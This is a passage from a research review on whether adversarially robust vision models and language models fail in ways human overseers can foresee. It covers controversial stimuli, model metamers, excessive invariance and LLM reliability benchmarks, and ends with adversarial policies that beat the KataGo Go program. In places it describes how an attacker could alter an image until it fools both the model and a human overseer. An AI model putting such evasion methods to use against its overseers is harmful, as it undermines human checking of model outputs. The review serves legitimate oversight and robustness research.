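An attack can be visible without changing the parts of a picture that people use to recognise the object. *Adversarial Alignment* (Linsley, Feng and colleagues, 2023) examined attacks on 283 networks, using 1,000 ImageNet pictures. For each picture, it calculated the correlation between a map of the attack's changes and a map of the features people find important, such as an animal's face or a car's wheels. A high correlation means the attack mostly changed the parts that matter to people.

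Larger changes were needed to fool more accurate networks, but those changes matched the human maps less well. The correlation between the two was 0.38 for a network with 79% accuracy on ImageNet and −0.15 for the most accurate network, at nearly 90%. So a network can become harder to attack without failing in a more human-like way.

Adversarially trained networks did better than this trend, with fairly large changes and moderate correlations, but attacks on them still altered the background at least as much as the object. This may help explain why people could still recognise most of the pictures that fooled Bartoldson and colleagues' network.

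Linsley and colleagues got the highest correlations by training networks on the human maps, with a penalty for relying on different parts of the picture than people did. A ResNet-50 trained this way tolerated changes about 60% as large as an adversarially trained one did, and was 14% more accurate on ordinary pictures. Attacks on such networks might distort a monkey's face and leave the rest of the picture unchanged.

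Linsley and colleagues argue that attacks of this kind become less effective because they affect people in the same way as the network. This could help an overseer if a distorted face is a clear sign of tampering, but if the monkey now looks convincingly like a different animal, the overseer can no longer catch the error. Linsley and colleagues did not test whether the attacked pictures fooled people, so it is unclear which outcome would be more common.

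People can also remain accurate under other kinds of attack. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) tested six people on pictures altered with geometric masks, in a version of the attack that had been among the most successful against some of the models. With ten categories and no time limit, they scored above 93% at every difficulty level. So we can't infer much about how people will cope with other attacks from how often small pixel changes fool both people and models.

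### Overlap without identical boundaries

When the same altered picture fools a network and a person, it has crossed a boundary between categories for both, but not necessarily at the same size of change. In Gaziv and colleagues' experiment, people typically needed about twice as large a change as a robust network did before their answers were equally disrupted.

Suppose an attacker gradually turns a picture of a dog into a cat. The robust model switches to "cat" while most people still see a dog, and people switch only after roughly twice as much change. If the attacker stops soon after the model switches, an overseer who looks at the picture would probably catch the error. To get past the overseer as well, the attacker can keep changing the picture until most people see a cat too.

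Reznik and colleagues also point out that an attack can transfer from a network to people even if the two only partly correspond. An attack searches for changes that fool the network, and some of those will also fool people if the two share some features. A successful transfer therefore doesn't show whether the network and people would classify other pictures the same way. When Reznik and colleagues generated pictures on which robust models disagreed, each of the four main models predicted people's choices only about as well as chance.

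Partial overlap can still be useful. *L-WISE* (2024) describes using a robust network to teach people unfamiliar visual categories. The network predicted how hard each training picture would be to recognise, so that learners could start with easy ones. It also altered the pictures to make them easier to learn from. Learners became more accurate on new, unaltered pictures and finished training sooner. An overseer might use the same predictions to decide which pictures need a second opinion. However, the learners benefited from selection and enhancement together, so the result does not show how useful the predictions would be alone.

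## Where do robust models fail on images people find easy?

Robust models can confidently mislabel images that nearly everyone classifies the same way, and researchers who search for such images find them easily. When an attack sways both people and a robust model, the two must share some features. Searching for images on which they disagree tests where that overlap ends. The results are the strongest evidence against the hope that robust models fail where people do, but they don't measure how often such failures occur on ordinary photographs.

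### Controversial stimuli

Two classifiers can agree on almost every photograph in a test set and still have learned different rules. In *Controversial stimuli*, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019) designed images to tell such classifiers apart. One model confidently puts a controversial stimulus in one category, and a second model confidently puts it in another. Whatever a person answers, at least one of the models must be wrong, so nobody has to assume a correct label in advance. Ordinary attacks, by contrast, assume that a small change leaves the true label the same.

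Golan and colleagues adjusted random noise until two models disagreed about the resulting image. Thirty people rated how likely each digit was to be present in images made with handwritten-digit classifiers, and 60 people did the same for CIFAR-10 categories. The researchers scored each model by how closely its ratings correlated with a person's.

On the CIFAR-10 task, the two adversarially trained networks predicted people's ratings better than the ordinary networks. Only a hybrid model, trained both to classify images and to estimate how probable an image is, did better. On the digits, a network trained with an ℓ2 budget beat the ordinary networks, but one trained with an ℓ∞ budget did not clearly differ from them. No model predicted a person's ratings as well as other people's ratings did.

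This counts in favour of adversarial training. However, many of the images looked like noise to people, especially those that two ordinary networks classified differently. Finding a 7 in noise is a strange mistake, but classifiers learn to tell digits from one another, not from meaningless patterns. Images in which people can see something would be a more relevant test for an overseer.

### Setting robust models against one another

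Reznik and colleagues made such images in 2026 with BigGAN, a network that turns a list of numbers into a realistic picture. (An earlier paper, *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (2018), had used image generators to attack digit classifiers with certified defences.) They took four robust ImageNet classifiers, two convolutional networks and two transformers, all trained with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. The search for each image had four steps:

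1. Choose two of the classifiers and give each a different target category, such as "lion" for the first and "race car" for the second.
2. Generate 22 candidate pictures. Each comes from 130 numbers, of which 128 control the picture's details and two control the mix of the target categories.
3. Have both classifiers score every candidate.
4. Generate new candidates similar to the best ones, and repeat for up to 500 rounds.

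The best candidates are those with the lowest value of

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log f_1(A\mid x) - \log f_2(B\mid x)$$

where *f*₁(*A* | *x*) is the probability that the first classifier gives to its target *A* for picture *x*, and *f*₂(*B* | *x*) is the same for the second classifier and *B*. The value approaches zero only when both classifiers are almost certain of their different answers.

Reznik and colleagues used eight categories and kept the three most controversial pictures for every combination of models and targets, 1,008 in total. Sixty people judged them online with no time limit, ten per picture. They chose between the two target categories without knowing where the labels came from. For each answer, they said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing. The table shows how often a person's choice matched the answer of a model the picture targeted, and how often it matched the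 majority of the other people.

| Judgments | Match with a targeted model | Match with other people's majority |
|---|---|---|
| All | 48.6–51.3% | 85.0–86.8% |
| Pictures on which all ten people agreed | 45.3–54.5% | 100% by definition |
| Answers marked "certain" | 48.0–52.6% | 92.6–93.5% |

The models were right no more than about half the time, even on pictures that everyone classified the same way. An overseer who looked at those pictures would probably notice the models' mistakes, but would have had little reason to expect them beforehand.

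### Did the method force the result?

Part of this result follows from the test's design. The two targeted models always gave opposite answers and people had to choose one of them, so exactly one model matched the human answer each time. The four models' scores therefore had to average about 50%. Even two almost perfect models would average 50% on the few pictures where they disagreed.

But the arithmetic doesn't determine how the matches divide among the models. Reznik and colleagues simulated people whose choices followed one of the four models, but with as much inconsistency as real people showed. That model scored between 85.5% and 87.9% on the pictures that targeted it, which would have left the other three averaging about 38%. With real people, no model stood out and none of the six pairs departed significantly from an even split, so none of the four models matched human judgment closely.

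Pictures aimed at other models give a better estimate of the gap between models and people. Reznik and colleagues tested each of the four models on pictures designed to make the other three disagree, and it matched people 64.6% to 72.0% of the time. They also tested 17 other robust models that had played no part in making the pictures. Those models matched people 60.7% to 73.2% of the time, with an average of 67.3%, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The design did not force this gap. A model that always gave the majority answer would have scored about 86% to 88%.

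The 17 models disagreed with one another about as often as they disagreed with people, and two models agreed 67.2% of the time on average. When two models disagree in a two-way choice, exactly one of them matches the person. Comparing a robust model with a second one would therefore have revealed about half of the first one's mismatches with people and missed the other half, where both models gave the same answer.

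Models did not agree with people more when they were more robust, larger, or more accurate on ordinary photographs. But the comparison included only 17 models, so it could have missed a weak or moderate relationship.

People and models agreed slightly more when the measure counted how sure they were as well as their yes-or-no answers. On this measure, which runs from −1 to 1, the two convolutional networks scored 0.10 and 0.15 on the pictures that targeted them. Both scores were significantly above zero, but the transformers' were not. People's answers were consistent enough to allow a score of over 0.7 across the full set of pictures.

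The experiment has several limits:

- All the models came from work on one kind of attack, with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255.
- People had only two options, so someone who saw neither a lion nor a race car still had to pick one. Some of the pictures were ambiguous or hard to describe.
- The search selected pictures that cause disagreement, so 67.3% is not an estimate of how often robust models agree with people on everyday photographs.
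- Reznik and colleagues tested no ordinary models, so their results can't show whether adversarial training narrowed the gap or widened it. Golan and colleagues' results suggest that it narrowed it.

People may have similar blind spots, but nobody can run this search on a person to find out, because it needs thousands of precise answers about slightly different pictures. If people do have them, the models may be less unusual than they seem, but an overseer would still have to deal with the models' blind spots.

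### Model metamers

Another way to find a model's blind spots is to look for different images that it treats as the same. In colour vision, metamers are lights with different mixtures of wavelengths that look identical to people. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) created the equivalent for models in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. A model metamer is an image that produces nearly the same activity inside a network as a natural image does, regardless of how it looks to a person.

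They recorded the activity *A* that a photograph caused at one stage of the network. Then they started from noise and adjusted it to minimise

$$\frac{\lVert A - A'\rVert}{\lVert A\rVert}$$

where *A*′ is the activity that the new image causes. They kept an image only if its activity matched the photograph's far better than chance and the network gave both the same label. If a network ignores only what people ignore, then people should recognise a metamer made from an elephant photograph as an elephant.

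People mostly could not recognise metamers from ordinary networks. About 20 people in each experiment saw images for 300 milliseconds and chose from 16 categories. They did little better than guessing on metamers from the last stages, many of which looked like noise. Training networks on restyled pictures makes them rely more on shape, but it did not make their metamers easier to recognise. Networks trained on much larger collections also had unrecognisable metamers.

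Metamers from all five adversarially trained vision models in the main experiments were significantly more recognisable than those from ordinary networks. Training with random changes of the same size gave no such benefit, so adding noise to the training pictures can't explain the improvement. But late-stage metamers from every robust model were still harder to recognise than natural images. The 16-option format probably hid some of this difference, because people can sometimes guess the right category from a badly distorted picture.

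Robustness did not reliably predict how recognisable a model's metamers were, just as it was an unreliable guide in Reznik and colleagues' experiment. Across 25 robust models, the correlation was 0.31 (p = 0.099), which is suggestive at most. Feather and colleagues also found no significant correlation between recognisability and models' accuracy on unfamiliar pictures, including those in the 2021 benchmark used for most of the error-consistency results.

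Like people, other networks usually could not recognise the metamers of ordinary networks. They recognised those of robust networks more easily, which suggests that adversarial training removes some of a network's individual quirks. Feather and colleagues found a strong correlation between how well other networks recognised a model's metamers and how well people did. Developers could therefore use other networks to screen a new model for blind spots before paying for human tests.

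### How the search method affects the verdict

Any photograph has a huge number of metamers, and the search method determines which ones researchers find. Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?*, argue that this is the main reason earlier studies reached conflicting conclusions. They compared three searches by adding a term *R* to the quantity being minimised:

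$$\frac{\lVert g(x_t) - g(x)\rVert}{\lVert g(x_t)\rVert} + \lambda R(x)$$

Here *x*ₜ is the original photograph, *x* the new image, *g* the network's internal activity, and λ the weight of the extra term *R*. In a plain search, *R* is zero. A second search uses *R* to favour smooth images that look more natural. Nanda and colleagues introduced a third, which uses *R* to favour images that look as different from the photograph as possible.

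The table gives the share of resulting images that looked more like the photograph than like the noise the search started from. The scores come from LPIPS, a software measure of how similar two images look to people. The ℓ2 budget is 3 for the robust ImageNet network and 1 for the robust CIFAR-10 networks.

| Network | Plain search | Favouring natural-looking images | Favouring images unlike the photograph |
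|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet, ordinary | 0% | 16% | 0% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet, robust | 51% | 46% | 14% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, ordinary | 0% | 21% | 1% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, robust | 63% | 79% | 0% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10, robust | 0% | 41% | 1% |

In 2019, Engstrom and colleagues used a plain search for the images that supported their idea of a "human prior". Adversarial training makes a large difference to both ResNets in that search, but most of the benefit disappears in the third search. So a robust network may usually group images that look alike to people, but also group some that look nothing alike.

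Nanda and colleagues recommend the plain search for comparing models, because the third search makes almost every model look equally bad. That makes sense for a ranking, but an overseer who expects attackers should care more about the third column, since an attacker would look for the worst case.

The exact percentages are uncertain because they rely on LPIPS, which is evidently stricter than people. People judged that 99.5% of the plain-search images from the robust ResNet-50 looked more like the photograph than the noise, compared with about 54% according to LPIPS. The third search also used LPIPS to make its images look different, so LPIPS may overstate how different they look, and no people judged those images. However, the paper's examples look nothing like the original photographs.

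The 99.5% figure is consistent with Feather and colleagues' finding that metamers from robust networks are hard to recognise. Their participants had to name the object after a brief glimpse, whereas choosing between a photograph and noise requires only a vague resemblance.

Network design also mattered. The robust VGG16 resisted attacks almost as well as the robust ResNet-18 (48% accuracy compared with 51%), but the plain search found almost no images from the VGG16 that resembled the photographs.

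### Excessive invariance

A robust model can keep its answer even when the object itself has changed, a failure that Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, call excessive invariance. For an image *x*, they define the smallest change that makes people see something else:

$$\varepsilon^*(x) = \min\{\lVert\delta\rVert : \text{people give } x+\delta \text{ a different valid label}\}$$

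If the perturbation budget is larger than ε\*, a model that is fully robust around *x* must mislabel an image that people may find easy. If the budget is smaller, the model may be vulnerable to larger changes that people would ignore. No single budget prevents both problems, because pixel distance is a poor measure of how different two images look. In one of Tramèr and colleagues' examples, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple changes the image by an ℓ2 distance of 19, while random noise of the same size is too faint to notice.

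Robust models are especially prone to missing small objects. Suppose a distant animal in one of the nature reserve's photographs covers 33 pixels, and each of its colour values differs from the grass by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Painting over the animal with grass would change the image by an ℓ2 distance of about 3. A model perfectly robust at that budget would give the same label with or without the animal. An overseer who knows the budget could foresee this failure, even though it is not very human-like.

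Tramèr and colleagues tested the idea on handwritten digits, the only images on which anyone had trained models to resist large changes. A program altered 100 digits to look like the nearest example of another digit, and one of the researchers altered 50 more by hand. Forty people then labelled the results. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4, which lets each pixel change by up to 40% of its range, at least 70% of people agreed on a new label for 37% of the program's images and 88% of the handmade ones.

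When images were altered enough that people gave them a new label, every robust model kept the old label more often than an ordinary network did. With alterations limited to a budget of 0.3, the ordinary network gave the new label 33% of the time, and a network adversarially trained at that budget never did. Tramèr and colleagues also trained networks at a range of budgets and found that larger budgets led to less agreement with people. Even the networks trained at small budgets agreed with people less than the ordinary network did.

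The most striking case was a model mathematically proven to keep the correct label on 87% of test digits under any change of up to 0.4. It kept the original label on 96% of the program's 100 images but agreed with people on only 63%. On the handmade images, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof was valid, but the changes had made the original label wrong for many of the digits.

These budgets are far larger than those used for photographs, such as 4/255, which is under 2% of the pixel range. Tramèr and colleagues expected the same problem to appear in photographs once models could resist larger changes. Hints of it already appear at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, such as the horse that an attack made look partly like a dog.

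Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, looked for similar failures in ImageNet classifiers, without limiting the size of the change. They started with a photograph of, say, a goose and moved it step by step towards a photograph of a terrier. From each step they removed the part that would change the model's confidence in "goose":

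$$\Delta_\perp = \eta\left(\Delta - \frac{\Delta\cdot g}{\lVert g\rVert^2}\,g\right)$$

Here Δ is the remaining difference from the terrier photograph, *g* is the gradient of the loss, and η sets the step size. A small correction after each step kept the confidence high. The final image looked like the terrier, but the model still labelled it "goose" with high confidence.

This worked on both an ordinary and a robust ResNet-50, but the changes were harder to hide with the robust one. With the ordinary network, the final image typically differed from the terrier photograph by two steps out of 255 in each colour value, so it resembled an ordinary attack on that photograph. With the robust network, the difference was about seven steps, and faint traces of the first photograph were sometimes visible.

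Balasubramanian and colleagues also blended the starting photograph with pairs of these final images. Across the blends, average confidence in the starting category was 0.56 for the ordinary ResNet-50 and 0.83 for the robust one, which they take as evidence that adversarial training makes excessive invariance worse. The evidence is mixed, because the average for DeiT-S, a small transformer, was 0.68 for the ordinary version and 0.59 for the robust one, though the robust version was also less confident about the original photographs. They also did not ask people to label the blends, and a mixture of a goose, a terrier and a meerkat may have no correct label.

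### Why training leaves these gaps

These failures all occur because adversarial training constrains a model's answers only close to its training images. In a 224 × 224 photograph, an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 allows an ℓ2 change of at most about 6, while unrelated photographs are typically 130 apart. Beyond that range, the boundary between "lion" and "race car" depends on side effects of the network's design, its starting weights and the rest of its training.

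This would explain why robust models disagree with one another about as much as they disagree with people, and why a higher robustness score, which measures behaviour close to photographs, predicts agreement so poorly on images further from them. The small rise in error consistency on distorted photographs is compatible with this, because those tests use different images and nobody chose them to make robust models disagree.

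Excessive invariance can occur inside the budget, but it also depends on what the training set leaves out. The standard dataset of handwritten digits contains only clean, centred examples, and probably none that lie between a 3 and a 5. A network can therefore do well in training by relying on features that work only in that dataset. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of the number of bright pixels, which helps to identify an 8 in this dataset but would not in general. Adding rotated and shifted digits to the training set made such shortcuts less useful and brought the networks closer to human judgments, although those trained at large budgets still did worse than an ordinary network.

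Reznik and colleagues suggest training models to learn what images of each category look like, instead of only how to tell the categories apart. This might still guide a model's answers on images less like those it was trained on. The results for Imagen and for Golan and colleagues' hybrid model give this idea some support, but the results for ABS, a generative digit classifier, are mixed. ABS predicted people's ratings of controversial digits better than any other model Golan and colleagues tested. Yet on digits Tramèr and colleagues had altered within a budget of 0.4, it chose the new label people gave only 18% of the time, compared with 51% for an ordinary network.

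## Can people forecast a model's mistakes?

People can forecast some of a model's mistakes, mainly when they have watched the model work and its mistakes follow a simple rule. Their own sense of what is difficult is a less reliable guide.

### Guessing which wrong label a model gave

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) told people about a machine that names what is in a picture and sometimes gives surprising answers. They then showed pictures that had produced such answers and asked people to guess what the answers were. Some pictures were abstract patterns, such as a golden blob that AlexNet labelled "bagel". Others looked like television static, or were digits, photographs and computer-drawn objects that an attacker had altered. Each experiment had about 200 participants, except for one with 400.

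Zhou and Firestone reported that 81% to 98% of people, depending on the experiment, matched the machine more often than chance. These percentages can be high even if most people barely beat chance, because they count those people the same as someone who is always right. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) used the same data to calculate how often the average person matched the machine.

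| Pictures | Options | Chance | Average match | People above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract patterns | machine's label or a random one | 50% | 74.2% | 98% |
| Abstract patterns | machine's first or second choice | 50% | 61.6% | 91% |
| Abstract patterns | 48 labels | 2.1% | 10.1% | 88% |
| Television static | 8 pictures for each label | 12.5% | 29.0% | 81% |
| Altered digits | 9 other digits | 11.1% | 16.0% | 89% |
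| Photographs with an altered corner | machine's label or a random one | 50% | 73.5% | 87% |
| Altered 3D objects | machine's label or a random one | 50% | 59.6% | 83% |

The two measures differ most when people chose from 48 labels. Random guessing would produce an average of one match with the machine in 48 pictures, so anyone with two or more matches counted as agreeing with it, as did half of those with exactly one. Under that rule, 45% of people guessing at random would count as agreeing with the machine.

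Zhou and Firestone also ran a version with 48 labels in which people said what each picture looked like, without thinking about the machine. Their labels matched the machine's 10.0% of the time, almost exactly as often as the labels from people who were trying to guess its answer. So the guessers probably had no special insight into the machine and just picked the label that looked best to them, which was sometimes the machine's label too.

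Dujmović and colleagues then ran five experiments of their own, which showed how much the results depend on the answer options and the pictures. The network labelled one pattern, which contained a bright orange curve, "volcano" with over 99% confidence. When people saw ten such patterns, each with the network's label and three random ones, they chose the network's label 49.8% of the time. When the other options also fitted the pattern (a lighter, a missile and a table lamp for the orange curve), this fell to 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected by chance. For patterns that other people had rated as least like their labels, it fell below chance even with random options. On new pictures that resembled static, made to fool AlexNet and a ResNet-18, people did no better than chance on any of them.

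People can therefore often rule out labels that look nothing like the picture, but they can seldom pick the network's label from several plausible ones. These experiments used only networks without robust training. A robust network's wrong label is probably easier to guess, because in Gaziv and colleagues' experiment, attacks on robust networks often led people to the same wrong answer as the network.

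Even perfect guesses of this kind would not identify which inputs a model will get wrong, which is what an overseer most needs to know. Zhou and Firestone's participants already knew that the machine had given a surprising answer. A warden may be able to guess that the model would label a misclassified badger a heron, but he still has to work out which badgers it will misclassify.

### Predicting when a model will fail

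Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018) tested this second kind of forecast in *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* They used a model that answers questions about pictures, such as "What room is this?" Each participant saw one question paired with 100 pictures. In one task, participants predicted whether the model would answer correctly, and in another, its exact answer. Some participants were told what the model had done after each of the first 50 pictures. The scores below come from the last 50, when no one received feedback.

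| Task | Simple guess | People without feedback | People with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the model be right? | 58.3% (always "yes") | 62.7% | about 75.8% |
| What will it answer? | 31.4% (its commonest answer to that question) | 21.3% | 51.1% |

Without feedback, people could hardly predict which questions the model would get wrong. They became much better after fifty examples because the model's mistakes followed patterns they could learn. The model tended to answer that it wasn't raining whatever the picture showed, and it estimated the number of people from the general look of the scene. Few people would make these mistakes, so the improvement didn't depend on the model's errors being human-like. This fits Bansal and colleagues' finding about errors that follow a simple rule.

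The experiment made the model's habits unusually easy to spot because each person saw the same question over and over. The model was also weak and got about 42% of its answers wrong in the first task. An overseer of a better model would see far fewer mistakes in 50 examples and might need hundreds of examples to find a pattern.

People did not have the model's probabilities for all 1,000 possible answers. A small network trained on them predicted the model's failures with 81% accuracy. The network had far more than 50 training examples, so the comparison with people isn't fair, but the result suggests that many of the failures that surprised people were predictable.

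### Do explanations help?

Chandrasekaran and colleagues also showed some participants explanations of the model's behaviour. One was a chart of its confidence in its top five answers, without the answers themselves. The others were heat maps showing which parts of the picture most influenced the answer, and one of these also showed which words of the question did. None of the explanations significantly improved people's predictions, with or without feedback.

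Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) found that explanations do help in some cases, in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. Participants studied five pictures along with a classifier's answers and, in some groups, a heat map for each. They then predicted its answers on seven new pictures without heat maps, and went through this cycle three times. There were three tasks, with about 240 people in each:

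- telling huskies from wolves, with a classifier that relied on the background, such as snow or grass
- telling apart two families of leaves that look alike to non-experts
- telling kit foxes from red foxes, with an ordinary ResNet-50 that often confused them

The table gives the average share of the classifier's answers that people predicted correctly, for two of the six kinds of heat map.

| Task | No explanation | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
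|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 61.6% | 82.5% | 74.0% |
| Leaves | 75.2% | 82.6% | 85.0% |
| Kit fox or red fox | 59.9% | 53.7% | 55.6% |

In the two animal tasks, the classifier was wrong on half of the pictures, so someone who always predicted that it would name the real animal would have scored 50%. The heat maps were most useful with the huskies and wolves, where they highlighted the background and so revealed that the classifier was relying on it rather than on the animal.

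With the foxes, none of the six kinds of heat map helped. Colin and colleagues suggest that heat maps show which parts of an image influence a classifier but not which features of those parts matter. A bright patch over a fox's ears doesn't show whether their length, shape or colour mattered. In support of this, they found that heat maps helped less when the highlighted parts of the two categories looked more alike.

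The fox result is evidence that human-like errors can be hard to foresee. People confuse similar foxes too, so anyone could have predicted that a classifier would sometimes do the same. But even with practice, people were only slightly better than chance at predicting which foxes it would confuse.

None of these forecasting experiments compared a robust model with an ordinary one, so they can't show whether robustness training makes errors easier to foresee. Colin and colleagues' method could test this directly by giving one group an ordinary ResNet-50 and another an adversarially trained one. Both groups would need to see the same proportion of wrong answers. Otherwise, the robust model might seem more or less predictable just because it makes more mistakes.

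### Judging a language model by a few answers

People use language models for too many tasks to check a model on each one, so they see a few answers and guess how it will do on the rest. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied these guesses in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* Participants estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw its answer to a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgments on questions from 79 tasks, in subjects including law, chemistry and arithmetic.

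Most of the time, one answer did not change what people expected on another question, and wrong answers changed their expectations more often than right ones. The revisions were regular enough for BERT, a small language model, to learn to predict them. Vafa and colleagues then used BERT's predictions to stand in for people and scored how well those expectations matched the real performance of eight language models. The score for each question was

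$$\ell_\alpha = y\,b + \alpha\,(1-y)(1-b)$$

where *y* is 1 if the model answered correctly and 0 if it did not, and *b* is the probability of success that people expected. The weight α reflects the cost of trusting a wrong answer. Someone who would use the model when at least 50% sure of it has an α of 1, and someone who needs to be 99% sure has an α of 99. The researchers averaged the scores and divided by the highest possible average.

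GPT-4 scored highest at the 50% threshold (0.569) but lowest at the 99% threshold (0.379), where Alpaca, a much smaller model, scored highest (0.392). Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence where mistakes have serious consequences.

However, the two models' scores differ little at 99%. At that threshold, the score almost equals people's average doubt about the questions the model got wrong, so on average they gave both models a slightly better than 60% chance on those questions. People were too confident in every model on the questions it got wrong, which seems more important than the ranking. GPT-4's good score at 50% is also less impressive than it looks, because someone who gave every question the same 60% chance would score higher with a more accurate model, even if they couldn't tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

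Seeing a model answer one question correctly can also mislead people about similar questions. After Llama-2 correctly worked out where a player ended up in a puzzle about footballers swapping positions, people became more confident that it could solve such puzzles, but it then failed on an almost identical one. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports a related bias in which people expected an AI's abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they weren't.

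### Do language models fail on the questions people find hard?

If models failed mainly on hard questions, an overseer could check only those. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested whether they do in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, using 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families. They asked the models to add numbers, unscramble words, name cities, answer science questions and rearrange information. Each question had a difficulty score from 0 to 100, set to match the percentage of people expected to fail it.

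Models made more mistakes on harder questions, but there was no level of difficulty at which their answers could be trusted without checking. None of the LLaMA models in the study reached 60% accuracy even on the easiest questions. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mostly on questions of medium and high difficulty, with no clear gain on easy ones. An overseer who checked only the hard questions would have caught a large share of the errors but missed the errors on easier ones.

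Newer models were also more likely to give a plausible wrong answer where older ones had avoided the question. A user who gets an evasive reply at least knows that something has gone wrong. People whom Zhou and colleagues asked to check the models' answers often accepted wrong ones, even on questions they considered difficult.

Those models date from 2023 or earlier, as do the ones that Vafa and colleagues tested. More recent work still finds a link between human difficulty and model errors, but its strength depends on the task:

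- *SciPredict* (2026) had models predict the results of scientific experiments. They were more accurate on the ones that experts rated as easier and more feasible to predict. The experts' ratings were a better guide to accuracy than the models' own.
- *CREATE* (2026) used puzzles in which people and models look for a concept that links several pictures. Fewer models solved the puzzles that people rated as harder, but the correlation was modest (−0.33). People solved 26 puzzles that all eleven models missed.
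- *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (2026) tested AI assistants on questions about the EU's AI Act. Wrong answers became more common as the questions got harder, but errors in the legal references had no relationship with difficulty.

In the last case, checking only the hard questions would catch more wrong answers than checking at random, but no more wrong references. People may be able to foresee one error in a reply but not another in the same reply.

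Strong models also solve some problems that people fail, which weakens the link between human and model mistakes. In *The Shared Word* (2026), a test of Dutch word puzzles, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that all three human attempts had missed. An overseer who distrusted its answers to those puzzles would have been wrong most of the time. *KCSAT-ML* (2026) compared models' mistakes on Korean exam mathematics with the error rates of students nationwide, and found that how closely they matched depended on the model's family and ability, so what an overseer learns from one model may not apply to another.

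People can still learn an unexpected pattern of errors, though it may take them longer. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) proposes that people need fewer examples to understand a tool when it makes errors where they expect them. Human-like errors would then have an advantage at first, but it would shrink as an overseer gains experience.

### Failures on easy questions

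The best current models rarely fail on easy questions, but those failures are hard to predict. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) collected such failures in *Humanity's First Exam*, a benchmark of 544 simple tasks, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The tasks come in 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. At least three out of four people had to solve the original without tools for it to qualify, and most took about a minute.

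On a single try, the five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the tasks correctly. The average person solved 91% of the originals, so "easy" does not mean that people never slip. But the five models averaged only 86% on a stricter measure, which requires a model to solve all four tasks in a family four times each. Kelly and colleagues ran every task six times and calculated the probability of this as

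$$\prod_{j=1}^{4} \binom{c_j}{4} \Big/ \binom{6}{4}$$

where *c*ⱼ is the number of correct answers to task *j*. Suppose a model answers three of the tasks correctly every time and slips once on the fourth. Its single-try accuracy is 23 out of 24, or 96%, but the strict score for that family is only 5/15, or 33%.

A model's mistakes are easier to forecast if it fails on the same tasks every time. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, was right on 97.8% of single tries. If its errors had been spread at random, it would have got all sixteen answers right in only about 70% of families. It did so in 92.4%, because most of its errors recurred on the same few tasks. Someone who had tested it once on each task would know nearly all the ones it fails. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from tasks that a model got wrong every time, and half from tasks that it got right on some tries and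 wrong on others. Asking again would reveal many of these inconsistent errors, but nobody could reliably predict which try would go wrong.

A model's failure on one task did little to help predict its failures on the variants. Among the top 12 models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had failures on just one of their four tasks. People who expect a model to treat similar questions alike, as people did with the footballer puzzles, will therefore often be wrong.

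How difficult people found a task was also a poor guide to whether models would get it wrong. People did best on visual tasks and worst on mathematics and language, while models did the reverse. Across 19 narrower categories, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. In the final set of originals, models were right 89% of the time on tasks that all four people had solved and 93% of the time on tasks that three had solved.

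These figures exaggerate how poorly a task's difficulty for humans predicts model errors in general. Kelly and colleagues kept only tasks that at least one model had failed during development and where failure would seem absurd. This excludes the many easy questions that every model gets right. They also didn't ask people to forecast the models' answers, so the benchmark shows that surprising failures exist but doesn't measure how often an experienced user would be surprised.

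An overseer could still learn some general rules from the results. Visual mistakes made up 73% of the wrong answers, and many involved counting, judging positions or recognising partly hidden objects. But even the weaker models answered most visual tasks correctly, so checking every visual task would take a lot of work for each error found.

In *Humanity's First Exam*, different models often failed on the same task. In one family of spatial reasoning tasks, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant, and they made few mistakes on the other three tasks. That might let an overseer use one model's failures to predict another's, but Kang and colleagues found much less overlap in their test of questions about pictures. With unlimited viewing time, at least 85% of people correctly answered each of 518 questions. The eleven strongest models all got 261 of those right, and at least one model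 failed on each of the other 257. There were only two questions that nine or more of the models got wrong.

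## Does robustness training outside vision make failures easier to foresee?

Robustness training has left Go programs with weaknesses that an amateur player could avoid but nobody could have described precisely in advance. There is less evidence about language models. Training on known bad prompts doesn't let an overseer predict which new ones will work, and some of the models' errors vary from run to run, so nobody can forecast them individually.

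### How the weakness in Go programs came to light

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, usually 19 × 19. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and wins by controlling more of the board. KataGo is the strongest Go program with public code. It learned by playing against itself and chooses moves by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The December 2023 version needs only 64 search steps per move to play better than any person.

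*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes programs, called adversaries, trained solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo used no search. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too soon, and the same adversary lost all 1,000 test games.

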